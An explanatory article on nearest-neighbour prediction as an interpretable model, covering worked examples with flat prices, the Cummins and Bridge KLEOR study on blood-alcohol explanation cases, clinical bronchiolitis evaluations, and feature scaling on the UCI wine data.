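# Nearest-neighbour prediction as an interpretable model: explaining a new prediction by similar past cases

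## How nearest-neighbour prediction works and why it is called transparent

Nearest-neighbour prediction is a method in statistics and machine learning that estimates an unknown outcome from the outcomes of similar past cases. Estate agents do something similar when they price a flat from the sale prices of comparable flats. The formal version, usually written k-NN for "k nearest neighbours", replaces the agent's sense of what is comparable with a calculated measure of similarity. It can predict quantities, such as a price, and categories, such as a diagnosis. Because the program bases its answer on particular past cases, it can show those cases as the reason for the answer. Largely for this reason, surveys of the field list k-NN among the interpretable models, meaning models whose workings a person can follow.

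The *query* is the new case whose outcome we want to predict. A *past case* (machine-learning texts say "training case") is a stored example with a known outcome, and a *feature* is one recorded property of a case, such as weight or age. A *distance* is a rule that turns the differences between two cases' features into a single number, which is smaller when the cases are more similar. The *neighbours* are the k past cases closest to the query, where k is a whole number that the analyst picks.

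The program measures the distance from the query to every past case, keeps the k closest and combines their outcomes. It takes the average if the outcome is a number (*regression*), or the most common class, by majority vote, if the outcome is a class (*classification*). Little preparation is needed beyond storing the data and choosing k and the distance measure. Carnegie Mellon University's *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a set of lecture notes, recommends a software package that does not return a model object, because there is so little to store beyond the data set.

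### Pricing a flat from three past sales

Suppose an agent has to price a flat of 70 square metres, ten minutes' walk from the station, and has five past sales on file. (The numbers are invented.) To get a distance, the agent counts ten square metres of floor area as one unit and five minutes of walking as one unit, then combines the two differences like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

distance = √[(difference in area ÷ 10)² + (difference in walk ÷ 5)²]

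Sale A differs from the query by 3 square metres (0.3 units) and 2 minutes (0.4 units), so its distance is 0.5.

| Sale | Floor area | Walk to station | Distance from query | Price | Sold within a month? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 m² | 12 min | 0.5 | €310,000 | no |
| B | 64 m² | 14 min | 1.0 | €280,000 | yes |
| C | 86 m² | 4 min | 2.0 | €370,000 | yes |
| D | 55 m² | 20 min | 2.5 | €220,000 | no |
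| E | 88 m² | 22 min | 3.0 | €320,000 | no |

With k = 3, the neighbours are A, B and C, and the prediction is the average of their prices, (310,000 + 280,000 + 370,000) ÷ 3 = €320,000.

C is four times as far from the query as A and yet counts for just as much. A common variant therefore gives each neighbour a weight of one divided by its distance. A gets 2, B gets 1 and C gets 0.5. Dividing each weight by the total of 3.5 gives shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the prediction becomes 4/7 × 310,000 + 2/7 × 280,000 + 1/7 × 370,000 = €310,000. (A past case identical to the query needs a rule of its own, since one divided by zero has no value.)

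The last column uses the same flats for a classification problem, predicting whether the new flat will sell within a month. B and C sold within that time and A did not, so an unweighted vote gives yes by two to one. With the distance weights, A holds 4/7 of the total, so the answer changes to no. Both answers are calculated correctly, but they use different rules for how much nearness counts, and the agent chose those rules before the query arrived.

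### Every prediction is a weighted sum of past outcomes

All of these calculations have one form. Number the past cases from 1 to n, write yᵢ for the outcome of case i and wᵢ for its weight, and the prediction is

ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Every case outside the neighbourhood has a weight of zero. Each neighbour has a weight of 1/k in the plain version, or its share of the inverse distances in the other one. Classification fits too if one codes yes as 1 and no as 0. The sum is then the weighted fraction of yeses among the neighbours, and the program answers yes when that fraction reaches one half, which is how the Carnegie Mellon University notes define the classifier. With more than two classes there is one such sum per class, and the largest wins.

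The features affect the prediction only through the weights, which makes the rest of the sum easy to read. In the distance-weighted estimate, sale A contributes about €177,000 of the €310,000, B contributes €80,000 and C about €53,000. If a clerk had recorded B's price €35,000 too low, correcting it would raise the estimate by 2/7 of that, or €10,000, and the buyer could work this out on paper. One limitation is that a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so if the most expensive sale in the file is €370,000, the estimate will never be €400,000, however large the flat.

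The margin of the vote is also visible, but it is a rough guide to probability. Three equally weighted neighbours can only produce 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a vote of two out of three is not a precise estimate of 67 per cent.

The three prices range from €280,000 to €370,000, so €320,000 is only a rough estimate. The spread can arise because similar flats sell for different prices by chance, or because the neighbours differ from the query in ways that affect the price. The Carnegie Mellon University notes treat these as separate sources of error, called noise and approximation error. A list of prices doesn't separate the two, so the buyer has to guess from the features, such as C's extra 16 square metres, which may be responsible.

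The distances matter because k-NN always finds k neighbours, however dissimilar they are. If somebody asked the agent's program to price a castle, it would return three flats and their average price, and only the size of the distances would show that the flats were poor comparisons.

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) gives a list of this kind for a synthetic patient with two features, lung capacity and the level of carbon monoxide in the breath. Of the five nearest past patients, four did not have Covid-19 and one did. The distances run from 0.01 to 0.20, and the Covid case is the farthest away. It has 20 per cent of the weight in a plain vote, but inverse-distance weights would cut that to about 3 per cent. The list therefore supports the verdict of "no Covid" rather better than the four-to-one count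 suggests.

### What k does to the explanation

Going through the five sales with every possible k, with equal weights, gives this:

| k | Sales used | Predicted price | Range of their prices | Sells within a month? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | €310,000 | one price only | no (1 to 0) |
| 2 | A, B | €295,000 | €280,000 to €310,000 | tie |
| 3 | A, B, C | €320,000 | €280,000 to €370,000 | yes (2 to 1) |
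| 4 | A, B, C, D | €295,000 | €220,000 to €370,000 | tie |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | €300,000 | €220,000 to €370,000 | no (3 to 2) |

With k = 2 and k = 4 the price is the same to the euro. A buyer who asked for the reason would get two rather different answers, though: a pair of flats that sold within €30,000 of each other, or four flats scattered over €150,000. The answer to the yes-or-no question changes twice on the way down the table. (Analysts often pick an odd k for two-class problems, simply to avoid the ties.)

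Choosing k involves a trade-off between variance and bias. Averaging over more cases cancels out more of the chance variation in individual outcomes, but it also brings in cases that are less like the query. The standard way to choose k is *cross-validation*. The analyst splits the past cases into parts, usually five or ten, predicts each part from the others, and keeps the k with the lowest average error. The analyst leaves out the part being predicted because every past case is its own nearest neighbour, so k = 1 would otherwise always score zero errors.

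That criterion rewards accurate predictions, however long the explanation gets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared interpretable methods on a large collection of data sets and let the search for k run from 3 to 100, or to a fifth of the sample if that was smaller. A list of 100 past sales is still an exact account of where the price came from, but few buyers would read it. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey, likewise note that a very high k stops a person from simulating the model. They add that a user can raise or lower k and watch how the prediction responds. With the flats, this would show the user that the yes-or-no answer is easily reversed.

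### Origins, and a bound on the error

The idea that a new case will turn out like the most similar past one is so natural that it has no clear origin. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed it as a statistical method in 1951. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, published by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart in 1967, contains the best-known result on the subject, which is that with unlimited data, the rule with k = 1 makes errors at most twice as often as the best possible rule.

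The Carnegie Mellon University notes give a simplified form of the reasoning for two classes. Suppose that a fraction p of cases exactly like the query have the outcome yes. The best possible rule always guesses the more common outcome, and it is wrong with probability q, the smaller of p and 1 − p. As past cases accumulate, the nearest neighbour gets closer to the query, until its own chance of being a yes is also p. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong when the query and its neighbour have different outcomes. That happens with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which equals 2q(1 − q) and so cannot exceed 2q. If nine in ten such cases are yeses, for example, the best rule errs 10 per cent of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule 18 per cent.

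The theorem assumes that the past cases and the query are independent draws from the same population. There must be some chance of finding past cases close to the query, so the theorem does not cover a query in the middle of an empty region. The probability p must vary continuously with the features, at least piecewise. The bound holds only in the limit, as the number of past cases grows without end, so it does not guarantee anything for a file of five sales, or of five thousand. When cases have many features, the neighbours get closer to the query very slowly as the file grows. For regression with squared error, also in the limit, the factor is again two, and averaging over k neighbours reduces it to 1 + 1/k.

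Explanation by neighbours would also work best in the limit, because the neighbour is then nearly identical to the query. Real neighbours differ more from the query, and the reader has to judge whether those differences matter.

### Three meanings of "transparent"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three senses in which a model such as k-NN could be transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is *algorithmically transparent* if people understand how the learning algorithm behaves, for instance because they can prove that training always ends in the same solution.

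A person can simulate k-NN by hand with five flats. With 10,000 past sales and 20 features, one prediction takes 200,000 comparisons of feature values, which is too many to do by hand. Lipton observed that a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, can be enormous and still need only a short path of questions for any one case. Plain k-NN has no such shortcut, because every prediction searches the whole file. A buyer who sees three sales can still check the average, but has to trust that no other sale was closer. In large collections, programs often save time by searching only part of the data and can miss a closer sale, so the sales shown are the ones that were averaged but may not be quite the most similar on file.

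Nearest-neighbour prediction is decomposable only if its features are meaningful by themselves, as floor area and walking time are in the flat example. If the columns have names like "component 17", the model is not decomposable, however simple the averaging.

k-NN easily meets Lipton's criterion of algorithmic transparency because it has almost no learning algorithm to understand. Later authors have changed the meaning of the term. The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses it for the procedure that leads from an input to an output, and gives k-NN as its example because finding the most similar data point and assigning its class is a clear procedure. k-NN can hardly fail to meet this definition, so we learn little from the fact that it does.

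Barredo Arrieta and colleagues grade the transparency of k-NN by its features and distance measure. If the features are few and understandable and the distance measure is simple, a person can simulate the model. If there are more features, or the distance measure is more complicated, a person can still study the two separately. Beyond that, only the procedure remains clear, and users need mathematical and statistical tools to analyse the model. This seems the most sensible of the published answers, because under it transparency is a property of a particular k-NN model with particular data.

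### Neighbours as the computation, neighbours as an illustration

A better argument for k-NN than its simplicity is that its explanations are built in. A *built-in* explanation shows what the model computed, while a *post hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure run afterwards. A common post hoc explanation is a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Billa and colleagues stress that post hoc methods approximate how the model reached its answer and may misrepresent it, whereas an interpretable model's explanation is exact. In k-NN, the neighbours are the built-in explanation because the prediction is made only from their outcomes.

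A trained neural network assigns each case an *embedding*, a list of numbers that can be used to measure distances between cases. Lipton describes finding the query's nearest neighbours among the embeddings and showing them next to the network's prediction, an idea he traces to Rich Caruana and colleagues in 1999. On a screen, the result looks just like a k-NN explanation, but the prediction is computed differently. If someone changes the recorded outcome of one neighbour, a k-NN prediction moves by exactly that neighbour's weight times the change. The network's prediction stays the same unless somebody retrains the network, because it was not computed by averaging the neighbours' outcomes.

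*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues that if a k-NN program classifies an image by the most common class among the k most similar images, showing those k images fully explains the prediction. Molnar distinguishes models that are interpretable as a whole, models that are interpretable in part, and models whose individual predictions are interpretable. The image example illustrates the third kind.

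More recent work still treats k-NN as interpretable. Guidotti and colleagues name three families of interpretable models, based on feature weights, rules and stored instances. They put k-NN in the instance family, along with most systems for *case-based reasoning*, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar old ones and reusing their solutions. *Run like a Neural Network, Explain like K-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) assumes that k-NN is interpretable and aims to add some of the abilities of neural networks that it lacks. Billa and colleagues also count k-NN as interpretable, but they place it only under algorithmic transparency, with a simple probability model called naive Bayes. They class decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable.

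Their benchmark also gives some idea of how much accuracy an analyst gives up for the explanations. On 137 regression data sets, k-NN's results varied widely and it ranked in the middle, behind methods that fit a curve for each feature or search for a formula. On 79 two-class data sets, the scores of nearly all the methods overlapped so heavily that no stable ranking emerged. An analyst who wants an interpretable classifier may therefore lose little by choosing k-NN. Billa and colleagues did not try to measure interpretability itself, because there is no accepted measure. They listed k-NN as interpretable because it meets a definition, which did not require showing that readers understood its predictions.

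### Why these cases count as similar

A list of neighbours shows which past cases a prediction used, but not the distance measure that made them count as similar. In the flat example, the agent decided that five minutes of walking matter as much as ten square metres. If the agent had said twenty minutes, sale D would have replaced sale C and the estimate would have dropped from €320,000 to €270,000, still based on three real sales. How features are scaled, and whether several of them measure the same thing, can determine the prediction.

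Even a careful table of neighbours may not show how the distances were calculated. Guidotti and colleagues list the features, classes and distances of all five neighbours of their synthetic patient, but they give no formula, so a reader has to infer it from the numbers. The first four distances equal the sum of the two feature differences. The fifth fits neither that rule nor the straight-line distance used in the flat example. Under the straight-line distance, the third and fourth neighbours would trade places. Neither problem changes the prediction for this patient, but with k = 3 the swap would change which patients the doctor sees. Guidotti and colleagues also acknowledge that the distance can hinder human understanding when there are many features.

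The method's transparency also depends on whether a person can make sense of a single case. People can take in a photograph at a glance, but a past case made up of 300 laboratory values is hard to understand even when every value is shown.

Finally, k-NN has no summary of the model as a whole. In a linear pricing formula, each extra square metre might add €4,000 and each extra minute of walking might take off €2,000, for every flat in the city. The closest equivalent in k-NN is the file of past sales together with the distance. Billa and colleagues reply that one can in principle understand the model's behaviour everywhere by examining the stored cases, and that the influence of each feature is directly observable through the distance. But examining the cases is hard in practice if the file is large, and the claim about features is true only in a narrow sense. For sale C, floor area accounts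 for 1.6 units of difference and the walk for 1.2, which explains why C is a looser match than A. The buyer still cannot see how much of the €320,000 is for the floor space and how much is for the station.

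## Drinkers in Dublin pubs: which past case best explains a verdict

A k-NN program can always show its neighbours, but people may not accept them as a good reason for the prediction. In 2003 Pádraig Cunningham, Dónal Doyle and John Loughrey tested this with a program that predicted whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving, from details such as the length of the pub visit and the number of drinks. Gates and Leake know of no earlier experiment on past cases as explanations, according to their survey of research on case-based reasoning (CBR), *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. In the 2003 experiment's three conditions, the prediction came with a past case, a rule or no explanation, and the 37 participants judged how convincing it was. The participants found cases clearly more convincing than rules, according to *Cases are King*, a later experiment on the same subject by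 Gates, Leake and Wilkerson. Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, suggests that this is because rules can be complicated and confusing, whereas a similar case is a real past problem that most people can easily understand.

The participants in 2003 saw the case on which the program had based its conclusion. A year later, Doyle, Cunningham and two colleagues argued that a different past case is often more convincing. The *explanation case*, the past case that a person sees as the reason for a prediction, would then not be the nearest neighbour.

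### Why the nearest neighbour can be a weak reason

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, used data collected in Dublin pubs on one evening in February 2005. They excluded nine incomplete records, which left 127 drinkers. Each record has five features: the person's weight, gender, time spent drinking, units of alcohol drunk, and last meal (none, snack, lunch or full meal). The outcome is whether the person was over the limit, defined as a breathalyser reading of 36 or more.

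Suppose the program predicts that Tom, who weighs 80 kg and has drunk 10 units, is over the limit. (Tom and the other named drinkers are invented.) His nearest neighbour is Aidan, who weighs 78 kg, drank 11 units and was over. Tom can object that Aidan is lighter and drank more, so Tom himself could still be under. Brian, who weighs 81 kg, drank 8 units and was also over, is a more convincing precedent. If a heavier man was over the limit on less alcohol, Tom very probably is too. This is an *a fortiori* argument, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". If the program predicts that Tom is under the limit, the convincing precedent is somebody lighter who drank more and was still under.

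Cummins and Bridge describe this geometrically. The cases are points in a space with one dimension per feature, and the *decision boundary* is the surface where the predicted class changes. The ideal explanation case, unless the file contains an identical drinker, has the same class as the query and lies between the query and the boundary:

```
 Aidan -------- Tom -------- Brian -----|----- Eoin
 (over)       (query)        (over)     |     (under)
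                                    boundary
```

Eoin weighs 82 kg, drank 5 units and was under the limit. Brian is closer than Tom to the under-the-limit region, so Cummins and Bridge would call Brian the more *marginal* case.

The argument depends on knowing which way each feature pushes the verdict, as most people do for alcohol and body weight. The differences between the two cases must also push it the same way. If Brian had drunk on an empty stomach and Tom after a full dinner, Tom could object again.

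### Choosing the case with utility curves

The 2004 method, *explanation-oriented retrieval*, keeps prediction and explanation apart. The program first predicts the query's class with ordinary k-NN. It then discards every past case whose outcome differs from that prediction and scores the remaining ones for their value as explanations:

utility of a past case = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₘuₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

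Here m is the number of features, w is the weight of a feature, and u is a score that the program reads off a curve for that feature. The case with the highest utility becomes the explanation case.

The curves replace the usual measure of similarity, which treats one unit more and one unit less as equally different. For the verdict "over", the curve for units of alcohol is low for past drinkers who drank more than the person in the query, and falls further the more they drank. It is high for those who drank less, but declines gently as the gap widens, because the experts who shaped it thought very remote cases less convincing. The verdict "under" needs its own curve, which is higher for people who drank more. With suitable curves for weight and units, Aidan scores badly on both features and Brian scores well on both.

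Cummins and Bridge report a small test in which an expert compared the marginal case with the nearest neighbour nine times and preferred the marginal case eight times. The exception came when the nearest neighbour was identical to the query, as one would expect from the a fortiori argument.

The drawback is that somebody has to draw a curve for every combination of feature and class, ten for the pub data, and has to know what readers will find convincing. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, a survey of this line of research, note that Doyle's group had to redefine its utility scores halfway through one user study because the scores did not match the users' judgements.

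### KLEOR, worked through for one drinker

Cummins and Bridge designed KLEOR ("knowledge-lite explanation-oriented retrieval") to find marginal cases without curves, using only the similarity measure that the classifier already has. If a past case of the other class lies beyond the boundary, a case of the right class between it and the query should be marginal.

Tom's file has six past drinkers. All are men who, like Tom, drank for two hours on an empty stomach, so only weight and units differ. Cummins and Bridge divide each numerical difference by the range of the feature. If weights range over 60 kg and drinks over 30 units, one unit counts as much as two kilograms, and the distance can be counted in points, one for each kilogram and two for each unit. (Their similarity score is then 1 minus the points divided by 300.)

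| Drinker | Weight | Units | Breathalyser | Distance from Tom | Distance from Eoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aidan | 78 kg | 11 | over | 4 | 16 |
| Brian | 81 kg | 8 | over | 5 | 7 |
| Conor | 76 kg | 11 | under | 6 | 18 |
| Declan | 78 kg | 6 | over | 10 | 6 |
| Eoin | 82 kg | 5 | under | 12 | 0 |
| Fergal | 85 kg | 5 | over | 15 | 3 |

With k = 3 the neighbours are Aidan, Brian and Conor, and the vote is two to one for "over".

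KLEOR next uses a reference case on the other side of the boundary. Conor is the *nearest miss*, the closest past case with the other outcome, but he is a poor reference because he is lighter than Tom and drank more, which puts him in the wrong direction. He may have miscounted his drinks. A search for over-the-limit cases near Conor would return Aidan, the weak reason the program is meant to avoid.

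Cummins and Bridge considered two simple remedies. Setting k to 1 removes the problem but may reduce accuracy. Deleting past cases that disagree with most of their neighbours may remove correct but unusual ones. They preferred to change the landmark. The *nearest hit* is the closest past case with the predicted outcome, here Aidan. The program skips every miss that is at least as close to the nearest hit as the query is. Conor is 2 points from Aidan and Tom is 4, so the program skips Conor. Eoin is 16 points from Aidan, so he becomes the *nearest miss over the boundary*.

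The three variants of KLEOR use this landmark differently, and for Tom they give three different answers:

- **Sim-Miss** takes the over-the-limit case closest to Eoin. That is Fergal, at 3 points. Fergal is farther from Tom than Eoin is, so he does not lie between them. This can happen whenever the boundary is irregular.
- **Global-Sim** also requires the explanation case to be closer to Tom than Eoin is. Fergal fails, and Declan is now the closest to Eoin. Declan drank four units less than Tom, which supports the verdict, but he is also 2 kg lighter, which counts against it. The total distance hides this, because a large difference in one feature can make up for a difference in the wrong direction in another.
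- **Attr-Sim** checks the features one at a time and counts those on which a past case is closer to Tom than Eoin is. Brian passes on weight (1 kg against Eoin's 2) and on units (2 against 5). Nobody else passes on both, so the program shows Brian. If several cases had the same count, the one closest to Eoin would win.

Cummins and Bridge describe the Attr-Sim check as requiring each numerical value to lie between the query's and the landmark's. Their formula is looser because it compares only the sizes of the differences. Aidan passes on units, even though he drank more than Tom, because his 11 units are closer to Tom's 10 than the query's 5 are. The preference for cases near the landmark makes such choices less likely but doesn't rule them out.

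The program in the experiments also treated any two different meals as completely different, so "none" was no closer to "snack" than to "full meal". Cummins and Bridge point out that an ordered scale would suit this feature better, and that the lack of one may have harmed Attr-Sim and explanation-oriented retrieval in particular.

### What 180 comparisons showed

Cummins and Bridge randomly split the 127 drinkers into 85 past cases and 42 queries 100 times, giving 4,200 queries. When a method found no suitable explanation case, it used the nearest hit instead. They then showed 30 staff and students of their department a query, its correct verdict and two explanation cases from different methods, and asked which case convinced them more. Each person compared every pair of methods once, making six comparisons, so each method appeared in 90 comparisons overall.

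| Method | Fell back on the nearest hit | Comparisons won | Comparisons lost | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-oriented retrieval | 5% | 14 | 70 | 6 |
| Sim-Miss | 20% | 61 | 24 | 5 |
| Global-Sim | 41% | 36 | 47 | 7 |
| Attr-Sim | 24% | 57 | 27 | 6 |

Sim-Miss, the crudest variant, narrowly did best. It tied with Attr-Sim at 14 wins each when the two were compared, and led overall because it beat the hand-drawn curves 27 to 2. That result surprised Cummins and Bridge, who concede that their curves may have been wrong for this subject. Sixteen of the informants had already heard of marginal cases, but the other fourteen ranked the methods in much the same way.

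The three KLEOR variants chose the same case for 43 per cent of the queries. Shared fallbacks probably account for nearly half of this agreement, because by definition Sim-Miss can fail only when there is no miss over the boundary, and then the other two fail as well.

A more serious limitation is that Cummins and Bridge kept all fallback cases out of the 180 comparisons, so nobody chose between a marginal case and a nearest hit that a method had fallen back on. The results therefore rank four ways of finding an explanation case but don't show that any of them is better than taking the nearest one. Evidence on that question comes from the expert who made nine comparisons and from a later study by Doyle, Cunningham and the physician Paul Walsh, which had a less clear result. Gates and colleagues report that people in the later study favoured the marginal cases in decisions about bronchiolitis,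 a viral infection in young children, but not in the blood-alcohol task or in a third task, from an electronic clinic. Doyle's group suspected that the directions of the effects are harder to see in bronchiolitis because the subject is more complex. In the blood-alcohol task, a reader who already knows the effect of two extra drinks can presumably adjust for it without help.

### Clinicians judge a program for bronchiolitis

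The bronchiolitis program advised whether to admit a child to hospital. It gave a recommendation, a past case to explain it, a short text comparing that case with the patient, and an estimate of its confidence. Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, concluded that such explanations made the program more useful to practitioners.

Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008) give a more detailed and less encouraging account in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*. They collected data on 109 children in an emergency department in Bakersfield, California. Twelve clinicians rated the program's output for patients they had treated, and two specialists who had published research on bronchiolitis rated the same output from the records. The clinicians did not see the output until their next shift, so that it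 could not influence their treatment. The study therefore cannot show whether an explanation would have changed anyone's decision.

Walsh and colleagues measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians agreed moderately with the two specialists on whether the recommendation was right, at 0.49 and 0.53. They agreed less on whether the explanation case was useful, at 0.36 with one specialist and −0.02 with the other. The specialists' agreement with each other on usefulness was −0.01. The clinicians also rated the program higher than the specialists did. If two specialists in the same disease cannot agree on which past cases are useful, utility curves approved by one of them may not suit anyone else.

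A sample of the output shows how the a fortiori argument becomes less clear with more features. The program recommended admitting an infant aged 1.2 months and cited a child of 1.8 months as the precedent. According to the accompanying text, this child was older and had responded better to treatment, which makes the infant look like the stronger candidate for admission. But before treatment the older child had moderate chest retractions (the skin drawing in with each breath) and slightly less oxygen in the blood, while the infant had no retractions. On those features the precedent was sicker. Cummins and Bridge expected such mixtures to become more common as features are added. They also watched an expert struggle with explanation cases of 14 features, and suggested highlighting the important ones, though users might then suspect the program of hiding something.

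### Justification and transparency

Most of these experiments tested whether an explanation was convincing or useful. Cummins and Bridge distinguish *transparency*, showing how the program found its answer, from *justification*, supporting the answer and convincing the user that it is correct. They say that KLEOR is for justification.

If Fergal's breathalyser reading were wrong and he was really under the limit, the verdict on Tom would stay the same, because Fergal was not among the three neighbours. If the mistake were in Brian's record, the vote would change to two to one for "under". Yet Sim-Miss would have shown Tom only Fergal. Although the model is k-NN, this explanation is post hoc, because a second search produces it after the prediction. Cummins and Bridge acknowledge the point but think it "not a major decrease in fidelity", and add that their informants found the explanations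 quite convincing. But an explanation can convince people without showing how the program decided. Cummins and Bridge's view of the loss is fair when the explanation case happens to be a neighbour, as Brian is, but too generous to a method that can show a non-neighbour such as Fergal. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, went further and used past cases to support the predictions of models that are not k-NN.

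Searching for marginal cases also makes it more likely that the chosen case contains an error. Fergal was heavier than Eoin and drank the same amount, yet Fergal was over the limit and Eoin was under it. An unrecorded difference may explain this, or one of the records may be wrong. Cummins and Bridge warn that cases with wrong values tend to lie at the edge of their class, where KLEOR selects its cases. They suggest choosing a less extreme case among the eligible ones, though this weakens the argument somewhat.

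### A good argument for the wrong verdict

Both methods take the predicted class as given and look for a past case to support it. If the program had told Tom that he was under the limit, explanation-oriented retrieval would have found a strong precedent in Conor, who was lighter, drank more and was still under. The same records therefore support an a fortiori argument for either verdict. If readings always rose with alcohol and fell with body weight, and nothing else mattered, Brian's result would prove that Tom is over and Conor's would prove that he is under. Either at least one record is wrong or the features leave out something important, but a reader who is shown only one of the two men cannot see the conflict.

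The 180 comparisons could not reveal this danger because Cummins and Bridge showed their informants only correct predictions. They did recognise a related danger, that a single persuasive precedent can hide how close the vote was. For example, if two neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 each vote "over" and one with a similarity of 0.75 votes "under", "over" wins by only 0.80 to 0.75. They call explaining such a prediction with one precedent at least misleading and, in some fields, possibly dangerous.

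In their 2023 experiment, Gates and colleagues used 85 blood-alcohol cases and chose 12 queries so that the program got about half of them wrong, which they did not tell the participants. They analysed answers from 89 people, most of whom had a background in science or engineering. The participants saw four displays: the nearest neighbour alone, the neighbour with a table of similarities and differences, the neighbour with the same comparison in words, and the neighbour with the most similar case of the opposite class. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the explanation helped them assess the program's decision-making, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the program in future.

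All four displays scored above the midpoint on all three questions, even though the program was wrong half the time. Whether a prediction was correct made a statistically significant difference to the ratings. Gates and colleagues think wrong predictions lowered them, but say they cannot be certain. They also gave some participants a version of the program that asked for the facts one question at a time. They expected this to make the search for a similar case more transparent, but it had no significant effect. Gates and colleagues find this encouraging for programs that measure similarity in ways users cannot inspect. It is also a reason for caution about the ratings, since people felt just as well informed when they could see less of the process.

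Aryal and Keane raise a different worry about what readers learn from marginal cases. Their survey treats these cases as *semi-factual* explanations, which describe a change that would leave the outcome the same. Showing Tom Brian's record is roughly like telling him, "Even if you had drunk two units less, you would still be over." Cummins and Bridge hoped that people who saw enough of these cases would learn how each feature affects the outcome, but the psychological research in the survey suggests that the opposite can happen. In one experiment, people read about a man who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. When they learned that he would have reacted to the banana split as well, they judged his choice of dessert to be less of a cause. Tom might likewise conclude that the number of drinks hardly mattered. Aryal and Keane warn that such explanations both convince and dissuade,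 and that people could misuse them.

A possible remedy is to explain why the outcome would stay the same, for instance that Tom would still be over the limit after eight units because he had not eaten. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, tried this with invented loan applications. Their 15 participants preferred the longer explanation in 69 per cent of choices about accepted loans and 80 per cent about refused ones. As in most of the earlier studies, participants judged which explanation was more useful. The experiment did not test whether they understood the decision better.

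For close votes, Cummins and Bridge proposed showing an explanation case for each of the competing outcomes. Tom would then see both Brian and Conor, and could tell that the verdict was uncertain. However, people do not seem to like this. In the experiment by Gates and colleagues, the display with a case from each side scored lowest, about 0.4 points below the table of similarities on the question about decision-making. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, likewise found in a preliminary study that notes of caution seemed to damage users' confidence. But lower confidence is the right response to a doubtful prediction, so a low rating does not prove that the opposing case did harm. In the study by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh, opposing cases made little difference overall, but people found them useful when they thought the program's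 recommendation was wrong.

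## Wines from three grape varieties: how scaling and correlation choose the neighbours

A k-NN program uses a distance measure to find neighbours, and changing that measure can replace all of them. A dataset of 178 Italian wines illustrates this. According to *Wine* (1991), the dataset's page in the public archive of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), the wines came from one region but three grape varieties. A chemical analysis measured 13 properties of each wine, including alcohol, magnesium, hue and proline (an amino acid). The task is to predict the variety from these measurements.

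The page describes the data as a good first test for a new classifier, "but not very challenging". Its compiler recalls that the original file had around 30 variables, but has lost the list. The similarity of two wines therefore depends only on the 13 measurements that happen to remain.

### One term per feature

The straight-line distance from the flat example extends to any number of features. Its square is a sum with one term for each:

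d² = (difference in feature 1 ÷ s₁)² + … + (difference in feature 13 ÷ s₁₃)²

Each s is the difference that counts as one unit. The estate agent picked ten square metres and five minutes. An analyst who loads the raw file into a program sets every s to 1, often without noticing.

The fuzzy-tribble notebook *EDA* lists all the wines, numbered from 0, with the standard deviation of each feature, which is a measure of how far values typically lie from the average. Wine 60 has a proline value of 680 and a hue of 1.25. Wine 124 has 380 and 0.75. They differ by 300 and 0.5, so in raw units the squared distance on these two features is 90,000 + 0.25, and hue has practically no effect. The standard deviations are 314.9 for proline and 0.2286 for hue. Dividing by them gives

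d² = (300 ÷ 314.9)² + (0.5 ÷ 0.2286)² = 0.91 + 4.78 = 5.69

and hue now supplies 84 per cent of the total. A gap of 300 in proline is slightly less than one standard deviation, which is common in this file, while a gap of 0.5 in hue is more than two.

The raw result depended on the laboratory's choice of units. If the laboratory had recorded proline in thousands, the difference would have been 0.3, and hue would have accounted for 74 per cent of the squared distance without standardising. Hennig (2019), in *Minkowski distances and standardisation for clustering and classification on high dimensional data*, points out more generally that features with more variation have more influence on the distance, whether or not that is desirable.

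In the full file, the standard deviations imply that proline supplies 99.8 per cent of the average squared distance between two wines in raw units, and magnesium most of the rest. A program given all 13 measurements in these units therefore compares wines almost entirely by proline.

### Same wine, different neighbours

Dividing by the standard deviation turns measurements into *standard scores* (once one has also subtracted the average, which makes no difference to distances). *Min-max scaling* divides by the range instead, so that every feature runs from 0 to 1. Proline ranges from 278 to 1,680 and hue from 0.48 to 1.71. A third option is to sort the wines on each feature and use their *ranks*, with tied wines sharing an average position. Wines 60 and 124 compare like this:

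| Scaling | Difference in proline | Difference in hue | Hue's share of d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 300 | 0.5 | under 0.001% |
| Standard scores | 0.95 | 2.19 | 84% |
| Min-max | 0.21 | 0.41 | 78% |
| Ranks | 80.5 | 124.5 | 71% |

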